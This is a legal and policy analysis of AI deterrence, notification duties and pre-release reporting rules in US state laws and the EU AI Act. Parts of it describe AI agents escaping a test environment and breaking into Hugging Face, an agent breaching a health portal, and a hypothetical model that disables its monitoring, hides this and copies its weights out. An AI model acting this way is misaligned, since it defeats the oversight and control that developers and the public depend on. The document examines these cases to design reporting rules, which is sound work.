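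Whether the threat is lawful depends on which act is threatened. Bombing a data centre is plainly a use of force, and a cyberattack that physically wrecks the cooling equipment and chips probably is too. It is much less certain whether secretly sabotaging a training run counts, since it does no physical damage, and spying is not a use of force.

For the higher rungs, a state would need to show that it was acting in self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make that case in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replying to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, who had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this description fits the state bidding for total power, and that its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance.

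This argument fits the present law of self-defence poorly, though it is a reasonable one about who started the trouble. A state may use force against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent, and training a model is neither. Cormier and Hood rejected a self-defence argument for the B-52 flight because North Korea's nuclear tests did not amount to an attack on South Korea or show that one was imminent. An unfinished AI model is further from an attack than a working bomb. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and they may be right. Until then, a government that threatened to bomb a rival's data centre to stop a training run would very probably be making an unlawful threat.

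An unlawful threat would also weaken any agreement it produced. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. A government that admitted inspectors because it feared a missile strike could later claim that it had never validly agreed to them. States have seldom made this argument. The 1999 agreement that ended the war in Kosovo followed months of NATO bombing and the prospect of more, but few examined its validity. Still, a government with a secret AI project would have a strong motive to argue that its consent was invalid.

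### Can rivals see what they are threatening?

Critics have mostly attacked MAIM on practical grounds. Jason Ross Arnold's objection, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that neither the United States nor China can reliably tell how close the other is to superintelligence. He gives four reasons:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are visible but can mislead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with a model that had needed far less of them than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms.
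- A breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report it and governments to react.
- Many laboratories at many sites are doing the work.
- The spying that MAIM relies on is itself provocative, and a state that steals secrets to monitor a rival can also use them to catch up.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and order sabotage, which could start a needless conflict. Or they might miss a new model design and find out too late that China had won.

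*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that part of the proposal is circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a certain line, but without inspections they cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it. They could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, but that is more dangerous. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, since developers keep earlier copies of a model and can restart from them. It would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe.

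Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Without it, frightened governments would still spy and miscalculate, and under MAIM they would at least be expected to discuss their limits and build ways to check. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human help, which they consider visible enough. They expect that process to take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also argue that a vague line can still deter, noting that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response.

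Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the problem. But a government that has publicly promised to respond is under more pressure to act on doubtful evidence than one that has promised nothing, so a false alarm becomes more dangerous. Vagueness helps only if the other side is cautious, and a government that believes it is about to win or lose everything may not be. Their reply is weakest on MIRI's point about circularity. They expect deterrence to lead gradually to inspections, which leaves open how states would avoid mistakes in the meantime.

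If spies cannot see inside a rival's laboratories, they will probably pay close attention to what those laboratories announce. A developer might boast publicly, to impress investors, that its models now do all of its research. A foreign government that had adopted MAIM could decide that this justifies sabotage, and attack, even though the developer had threatened nobody.

### Agreeing before deployment

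A state that expects a rival to deploy very advanced AI within a year or two could also try to negotiate an agreement first. Each side would need to make two main promises: not to deploy such a system until it could show that the system would reliably pursue its developers' intended goals, and to use the system only for purposes agreed in advance. Both sides could easily accept medical research, but not work on new weapons. Some fields would be hard to classify, such as fundamental physics, which might produce either new energy sources or new bombs.

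The two sides would find it difficult to trust each other, but each could let the other inspect its data centres, examine the material it uses for training or receive advance warning of large training runs. They could even install controls that need both governments' permission before a run can start, as some nuclear weapons need two people to arm them. These measures might not be enough, and they depend on knowing where the other side's project is. An agreement therefore still faces Arnold's objection, but it has a better chance of overcoming it, because a state that has consented to inspection has less reason to hide than one that expects sabotage. Mistakes would also do less harm, since a suspicious reading would lead to a complaint or another visit before anyone considered an attack.

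A state could still back its negotiating position by threatening sanctions or a cutoff of chips and cloud computing. These threats are coercive but do not involve armed force, so an agreement that a rival signed under them would not be void on the ground that it was obtained by a threat of force.

### Do these rules carry over to companies?

Article 2(4) binds states, so OpenAI cannot violate it by publishing a blog post. International law treats a company's conduct as its government's only in limited circumstances, mainly when the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. Lubin's article is about how militaries prepare for war and doesn't deal with developers' announcements. Applying the four-part test to those announcements is an analogy, and any duty on developers would have to come from other law.

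Even as an analogy, the test does not cover the usual capability claim. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it warned about what other people might do with similar models. It made no demands and did not suggest that it would attack. International lawyers already distinguish warnings from threats. If one state tells another that a third is planning to attack, it has passed on information and made no threat. OpenAI's first statement about Astra is no closer to a threat. Both companies gave reasons to believe that an attack was possible, which bears on credibility, but neither expressed an intention to carry one out.

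The developer that threatens to cut off a hospital group is in nearly the opposite position. It has made a demand, chosen its target and shown that it can act, but its threat does not involve armed force, and it may be legally free to end the service. The law on threats of force can help describe this kind of pressure, but whether the pressure is acceptable depends on other law, as it does when a government threatens a company.

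Capability claims can carry duties even though they are not threats. In *Nicaragua*, the Court left states free to arm themselves because they are sovereign and had not agreed to a limit. Companies are not sovereign, so their governments can require them to report a dangerous capability or obtain a licence for it without first showing that they have threatened anyone. The danger of the model or the public's need for information would justify such a duty, and a lawmaker who described the claim as a threat would be relying on the wrong argument.

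A company's claim can become part of a state's threat. Suppose a developer publishes results showing that its model can disable industrial equipment, and a week later a minister in the same country mentions those results while demanding that a neighbour withdraw from disputed waters. The company's results make the government's threat credible. The developer may not have foreseen this, so it would be unfair to hold it responsible. But the neighbour now has reason to see the developer's data centres as military targets, a risk the company's staff might have wanted to know about before publishing.

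## When must governments give notice before using force?

The law on threats applies only when one government tries to frighten another. Governments also have duties to report military activities, whether or not anyone feels threatened. In the United States, the War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress. Several international agreements require states to tell each other about missile launches and large exercises. These duties can apply before any fighting, so they are a closer model for early duties on AI developers than the law on threats is. The duties between states have generally worked better than the War Powers Resolution.

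### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, after the Vietnam War had grown in small steps. The number of American troops in Vietnam rose from about 25,000 in 1964 to almost 500,000 in 1967, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Members of Congress concluded that ending a war is much harder than preventing or limiting one at the start, so they wanted to hear about military commitments early.

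The Resolution tells the president to consult Congress before sending forces into hostilities "in every possible instance", which leaves the president to judge what is possible. The firmer duty is a written report. Unless Congress has declared war, the president must send one within 48 hours of any of these events:

- US forces enter hostilities, or a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate that they soon will.
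- US forces enter another country's territory, airspace or waters equipped for combat, except for deployments that relate only to supply, replacement, repair or training.
- US forces arrive in numbers that "substantially enlarge" the combat-equipped forces already in a foreign country.

Only the first of these involves fighting or the prospect of it. The other two cover the kind of gradual build-up that led to the Vietnam War. The Resolution gives no number for a substantial enlargement, but a House committee illustrated the term in 1973. Sending a thousand more troops to the base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, which had 4,000, would require a report, but sending a thousand more to Europe, where the United States already had about 300,000, would not.

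A president who only moves troops has to notify Congress, but one who enters hostilities also faces a deadline. Congress has 60 days to declare war, pass a specific authorisation or extend the deadline. The 60 days begin when the president reports the hostilities or should have reported them, whichever is earlier. If Congress does none of these things, the president must end the operation, but can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need them to withdraw safely. Funding the operation does not count as authorising it.

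The Resolution originally let Congress stop an operation at any time by a vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled against such votes in 1983. According to Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026), to stop an operation, members must now pass an ordinary measure and then override the likely veto with two-thirds majorities. Congress intended its own inaction to end a war, but in practice a president who ignores the deadline can carry on unless Congress acts.

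### Who decides what "hostilities" are?

Presidents usually send the reports, but they describe them as "consistent with" the Resolution and avoid saying that they are reporting hostilities, which would plainly start the clock. Gerald Ford did say so in 1975, after the rescue of a merchant ship's crew, but by then the fighting was over. In principle the wording makes no difference, because the clock also starts when a report is due, but somebody has to decide when it was due.

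In 2011, President Obama reported the American air strikes on Libya two days after they began. When the 60 days had passed, his administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", a word the Resolution does not define. American forces were supporting a NATO mission, were not fighting on the ground and were in little danger. The operation lasted 222 days, and the House and Senate never agreed to approve or disapprove of it.

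This reading is defensible, since Congress wrote the Resolution with a war in mind that had killed tens of thousands of Americans. But The Cipher Brief points out that the Vietnam War also began with small, supposedly low-risk operations. If such operations are exempt, Congress loses its say when it could most easily use it.

The Trump administration took the argument further in 2025, when it began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs. It reportedly told Congress that the Resolution and its time limit did not apply, again because American forces faced little risk. Yet to justify the killings, it had already told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels.

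The American operation against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and President Trump reported it on 2 March. The 60th day after the report was 1 May. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that, as he understood it, a ceasefire pauses or stops the 60-day clock. The Resolution's limit runs in calendar days, and its text does not mention ceasefires. By then, according to Defense One, members of Congress had tried and failed six times to pass legislation stopping the operation.

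Courts have mostly stayed out of these disputes. After NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress without deciding whether President Clinton had broken the War Powers Resolution. A similar lawsuit over Libya also failed. So the president, who must report to Congress, also interprets when a report is required, and nobody else reliably corrects that interpretation.

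Presidents have followed the reporting requirement more consistently than the deadline, probably because reporting is little burden to them. Obeying the deadline might mean ending a war they want to continue, so they have a much stronger reason to conclude that the deadline period never began.

An AI developer required to report any "serious danger" would be in a similar position. It could decide that its safeguards made the danger less than serious, and it would be more tempted to do so if reporting meant halting work. However, a regulator can fine a company and take it to court, which Congress cannot easily do to a president. The regulator would first have to find out that there was something to report.

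### Missile launches and military exercises

States notify each other of missile tests mainly so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down, and it stays valid for four days in case of delays. The two governments send these notices through permanently staffed centres that they agreed in 1987 to set up.

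This agreement has lasted well. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it warned the United States about half an hour before firing a new missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the agreement does not cover missiles of that range.

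The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, extends launch notices to more than 140 states and to space rockets. It is not legally binding, sets no minimum lead time, and has a weaker record. Russia suspended its notices in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. China, Iran and North Korea have not joined, although China warned the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

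A notice is useful only if it reaches the people monitoring for an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that looked as if it might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

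Exercises are harder to define than launches, so the Vienna Document uses numerical thresholds. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which include the United States and Russia, adopted the document's current version in 2011. A state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise involving at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 large artillery pieces. It must generally invite observers if the exercise involves 13,000 troops or more. A state may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in any three years. The duties increase with the size of the exercise, starting with notice.

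Governments have found ways around these thresholds. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their exercise Zapad, 300 below the threshold for observers, while Western governments believed the true number was several times higher. Russia has also often used an exception for snap exercises: if the troops get no warning, the state need only notify others when the exercise starts.

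The Vienna Document also has a trigger that depends on judgement. A state worried by a neighbour's "unusual" military activity can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. Ukraine requested one in February 2022, as Russian forces gathered on its borders. Russia did not answer and invaded two weeks later.

No notification rule could have stopped that invasion. Still, rules based on an observable event and a number have advantages over rules about intent. A government that announces a missile test admits no hostile intent, whereas one that had to report "threatening" activity would be accusing itself. A numerical threshold also leaves less room for argument. Russia could give a false troop count in 2017, but it could not deny that 20,000 soldiers would exceed a threshold of 13,000. Other states can also check compliance. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes,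 so a government that launches without giving notice can expect its rivals to find out.

The drawback is that the number of soldiers is weak evidence of their purpose. An exercise with nine thousand soldiers requires the same notice whether they are rehearsing a defence or an invasion.

### What would the equivalent be for frontier AI?

Lawmakers could apply this design to three events in a frontier model's development: the start of a large training run, a test of dangerous capabilities and the first internal use. The examples below use invented numbers to show how a rule for each event might work and where it would fail.

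A developer might have to give 30 days' notice of any training run expected to use more than 10^26 computing operations. If it has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 4 × 10^19 a second, and a run of that size takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Developers plan such expensive projects in advance, so they could easily give a month's warning.

A training run is much harder to observe than a launch. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the same chips could be training a model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also stay just below the threshold, as Russia and Belarus claimed to do in 2017, or divide the training into stages and call each a separate run. The threshold would also need regular revision. Nine thousand troops mean much the same from one year to the next, but if algorithms became three times as efficient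 each year, then after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10^25 operations could produce the same capability as a run at the original threshold without triggering notice.

A domestic regulator could deal with some of this if it had the right to inspect the developer's computing records. It could check the total afterwards, and a developer that had given a false figure could not defend itself by interpreting a vague word. A foreign government would rarely have such access, so notice of training looks more workable between a company and its own government than between rival governments.

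Capability tests are more like missile tests, because outsiders can mistake them for attacks. Hugging Face had no way to know at first that the OpenAI agents breaking into its systems in July were part of a test. A rule might require developers to give an authority 24 hours' notice before running an offensive cyber test with more than 100 agents. The notice could list the test dates and the agents' network addresses, much as a missile notice lists the launch and impact areas. A company under attack could then ask the authority whether a test was running.

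But a notice describes only the plan, and the agents in July were not supposed to leave their test environment. Developers also run automated tests constantly, and an authority that received hundreds of notices a day might overlook the one that mattered, as Russia did in 1995. Worst of all, a developer could avoid the burden of giving notice by testing less, and then neither the company nor the government would know what the model could do.

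A rule on internal use might require a developer to notify an authority seven days before staff outside the training team start using a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, that notice would have been due on 17 February 2026, 49 days before the public announcement. It would have been the most valuable of the three notices because it would have come shortly before the model was used for real work.

It is also the hardest event for outsiders to see, and its starting point is unclear. The training team tries out early versions long before anyone else does, and colleagues may start using them a few at a time. Lawmakers could set a threshold, such as 50 users, but a company might then limit access to 49 people while thousands of AI agents did the work. The rule would have to count agents as well, or measure how much computing power the model used internally. Access logs could settle later disputes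 if the law required companies to keep them.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have taken a small step towards notifying each other about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. The two governments also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence".

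Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called an AI hotline between the United States and China "a step in the right direction". To show why it might help, he gave the example, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, of AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He wrote that it is unclear how the other government would show that this was not a deliberate attack.

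The 1988 agreement deals with a similar fear, but it requires notice before a launch, while the AI channel is for incidents that have already begun. A closer nuclear precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. That trigger is fairly clear, whereas the term "AI incident" could mean almost anything.

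Experts have suggested several ways to narrow it down. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group proposes that the trigger be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Australia has already reported a case of this kind, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

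Triolo's trigger would probably produce the earliest warnings, because an investigator can establish unauthorised access before anyone knows how much damage it will do, but it might also produce many notices. Chan's trigger would produce fewer, but a government could spend the crucial first hours arguing about whether the harm was serious, much as presidents have argued about what counts as hostilities.

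Chinese negotiators appear to recognise the problem. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* draws on conversations with people involved on the Chinese side to describe an agenda for the talks. The two countries would first define "major risk" and serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should follow if one side failed to report. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report is especially ambitious, since neither the 1988 agreement nor the Vienna Document sets a penalty for a missing notice.

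Progress since September has been slow. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He said he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Sharing test methods would not oblige either government to disclose what its companies' models had done in a test. Shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking whether the text defined an incident and who would staff the channel on each side.

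Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The main AI result that Bessent reported was an agreement between the leaders to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next formal round of the AI dialogue.

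In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries' talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Even the incident channel depends on what companies tell their own governments. Triolo thinks both countries need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they can agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without such rules, the US government might not learn that an American model had broken into a Chinese hospital's network until the Chinese government complained.

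## Which duties already apply before release?

Some of the domestic reporting rules that Triolo wants already exist in state law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first and has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed amendments to the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

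These laws require the fullest disclosure at release, but each has duties that can apply earlier. Most of these early duties are modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that became law mirror industry practice. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 itself that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

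### What counts as deployment?

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of their duties apply to "large" developers, those whose revenues, including affiliates' revenues, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines deploying a model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." Use inside the company is therefore not deployment. The definition also excludes access that a developer gives an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate the model. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, has the same definition. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures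 Act*, the text of SB 315 before final passage, also exempts access for research on the model.

The exception for evaluation matters most in a limited release. A model doesn't count as deployed when an independent tester uses it, even for months, but it does when a bank uses it to repair the bank's own software. Many partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card on 7 April. If Anthropic gave them access mainly to evaluate the model, California required no report before that date. If it was mainly to fix their own software, a report would have been due when they first got the model. The statute has no test for partners who do both.

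A large developer must publish that report before or at deployment. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

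The EU uses the term "placing on the market", which means supplying a model for distribution or use on the Union market for the first time, in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The imaginary developer in the last section, whose 100,000 chips took 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, would pass the EU threshold in under three days.

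### Notices, frameworks and summaries

The EU has the earliest duty that concerns a particular model. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, providers have to plan and allocate computation in advance. A provider can therefore know before training starts that its model will pass the threshold, in which case the two weeks begin as soon as it knows.

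New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state. The statement must list the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, but it does not have to mention any model or what the model can do. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". California does not require this filing.

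All three states also require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, though the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". In effect, the states require a review before heavy internal use but let the developer decide how to conduct it. The developer doesn't have to tell anyone that internal use has begun.

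Every three months, developers send the states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. A Californian developer may choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. In New York, the state's office must agree to the change, and the Illinois text contains a similar condition. Because the states don't receive the underlying test results, they depend heavily on how the developer describes them.

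All three laws prohibit frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition does not depend on deployment, so it covers a blog post about an unreleased model. As worded, it covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. However, it does not require developers to say anything, and it would hardly constrain a statement as tentative as OpenAI's first one about Astra.

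The revenue threshold leaves a gap in these rules. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and avoid false statements, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones. A well-funded company that sells nothing might train an extremely capable model and still have revenue far below $500 million. Safe Superintelligence may be in that position. California's summaries of internal use were meant to cover models that outsiders can't see, but such a company may not have to send them, even though it is the least likely to have outside users.

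### Which incidents must developers report?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
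- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring.

Only the deception category requires no harm, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers have nothing to report if a model lies to them in a test built to see whether it will lie, but they may have to report it if the same model hides what it is doing from its monitors during ordinary coding work. The exception would not obviously cover a test designed for some other purpose, such as measuring hacking skill.

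The harm requirement excludes some events that a government would surely want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft would not be a critical safety incident unless somebody was hurt. A test showing that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would not be one either. This fits poorly with the Legislature's finding in SB 53 that incident reporting will help the government respond when dangerous capabilities "emerge". California would learn of the test result only from a later summary of internal risks or from the report at deployment.

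The 24-hour rule has the same limitation. In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model has just given a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent and the developer finds out before anyone is hurt, the danger is imminent. Read literally, the rule still does not apply, because there has been no harm and the model has not deceived its developer.

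OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. Nobody was reported injured, and the damage was presumably well below $1 billion. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to California would depend on whether the agents had deceived the company, rather than just escaped their test environment, and whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception for tests might not apply, since OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking.

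The EU's definition of a serious incident also generally requires harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured. Kwon and Casper note that these reporting duties apply throughout a model's life, including to a covered model that is never released.

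| Law | Deadline for an incident report | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
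| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the incident | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

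Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the law as signed included the 72-hour rule. The rule differs from California's in when the deadline starts, as well as in its length. A Californian developer could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if it wants to keep investigating.

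The penalties differ even more. In the states, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose such fines on providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

### Does the EU Act cover models that nobody sells?

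The EU can impose its large fines only if the AI Act applies. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses this disclosure to ask whether the Act covers models that a company deploys only internally, and concludes that companies cannot assume it doesn't.

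The main difficulty is that the Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model combined with whatever people need to use it. Duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. A company also comes under the Act when it puts something into service "for own use", but that phrase applies to systems, not to models. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that uses a model internally nearly always connects it to tools, data and other software, so most internal deployments would qualify.

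The same recital contains the best argument on the other side. It says that the duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A developer might say that its research assistant is such a model. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

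That defence looks weak for the large commercial developers. If a model writes much of the code for a company's next product, it is hard to call that work inessential to the product. Kwon and Casper similarly think that the Act's exemption for scientific research does not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development. The defence is stronger for a company that sells nothing, since its internal work does not yet support a product. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves, so a court could still read the Act more narrowly.

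Whether these duties apply may also depend on where the company uses the model, because "own use" means use in the Union. An American company whose engineers use a model only in San Francisco could reasonably say that it has put nothing into service in Europe. If it gives the model to staff in a Dublin office, that argument becomes much harder to make.

Most companies cannot avoid the two-week notice in this way, because they intend to sell their models in Europe. The dispute matters mainly when a developer plans to keep a model for itself, either permanently or until it has built something better.

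### Is the American review voluntary?

The US government has no statute like these. It relies on developers to voluntarily let officials examine models before release. A 2026 executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," adopts a voluntary safety standard that, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), resembles the state laws.

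Voluntary review can still change how a company releases a model. In 2026, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 because of a government request. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but the government can impose export controls, as it did on two Anthropic models in June. It also buys AI services and influences future legislation. A company therefore has good reasons to agree even if nobody threatens it.

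That does not make the request a legal order. OpenAI may have agreed because it thought a staggered release was sensible, and it had released GPT-2 in stages without any request. Still, the arrangement has some of the effects of a duty without the usual protections. A statute specifies what triggers the duty, how long a delay can last and how a company can challenge it. When requests are informal, a company cannot know in advance which models will prompt one, and its competitors can't tell whether they would be treated the same way. Informal requests also give the government the least influence over developers that are willing to refuse.

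State law could make some federal standards binding on developers that opt into them. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document if the document's standards for reporting incidents are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of California's reporting rules. After that, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law, even if no federal agency could enforce it. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Illinois also requires independent audits.

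### One model under four laws

To see how these duties fit together, suppose that in 2028, when the main parts of all four laws are in force, a large developer with offices in the three states plans a training run above both thresholds. It intends to sell the model in Europe, where some of its first partners are based. It starts training two weeks after approving the plan and passes 10^26 operations 29 days later. Staff then use the model for six weeks before the company announces it. Partners begin using it in their own work a week after the announcement, and general release follows four weeks later.

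| Day and event | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: company approves the training run | Nothing due | Nothing due | Two weeks to notify the Commission begin |
| 15: training starts | Nothing due | Disclosure statement must be on file | Last day for the notice |
| 44: threshold passed, internal use starts | Review under the company's framework before "extensive" use; findings go into the next summary | As in California | Disputed, if staff in the EU use the model |
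| 86: announcement | No report due; false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk prohibited | As in California | Nothing new |
| 93: partners get access | Transparency report must be public | As in California | Model is placed on the market; detailed model report due under the Code |
| 121: general release | New report only if the model has changed substantially | As in California | Update if its capabilities or risks have changed materially |

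The Commission learns about the model 71 days before the public does, but the American states may not learn about it before the announcement. Summaries are due every three months, or about every 91 days, and only 42 days pass between the first internal use and the announcement. If the schedule is unrelated to the model's progress, the chance that a summary is due in that period is 42/91, or about 46%. If one was due on day 43, the next would be due on day 134, almost two weeks after general release. Even a well-timed summary would mention the model only if the company had finished a relevant assessment.

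An incident would trigger state reporting duties sooner. Suppose that on day 60, during ordinary work, engineers find that the model has been disabling its monitoring and hiding this from them, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report this to New York and Illinois by day 63 and to California by day 75, all before the announcement. It is less clear whether the EU would require a report, because its definition of an incident generally requires harm. If the model had also copied its weights to an outside server, the Code would probably require a report within five days.

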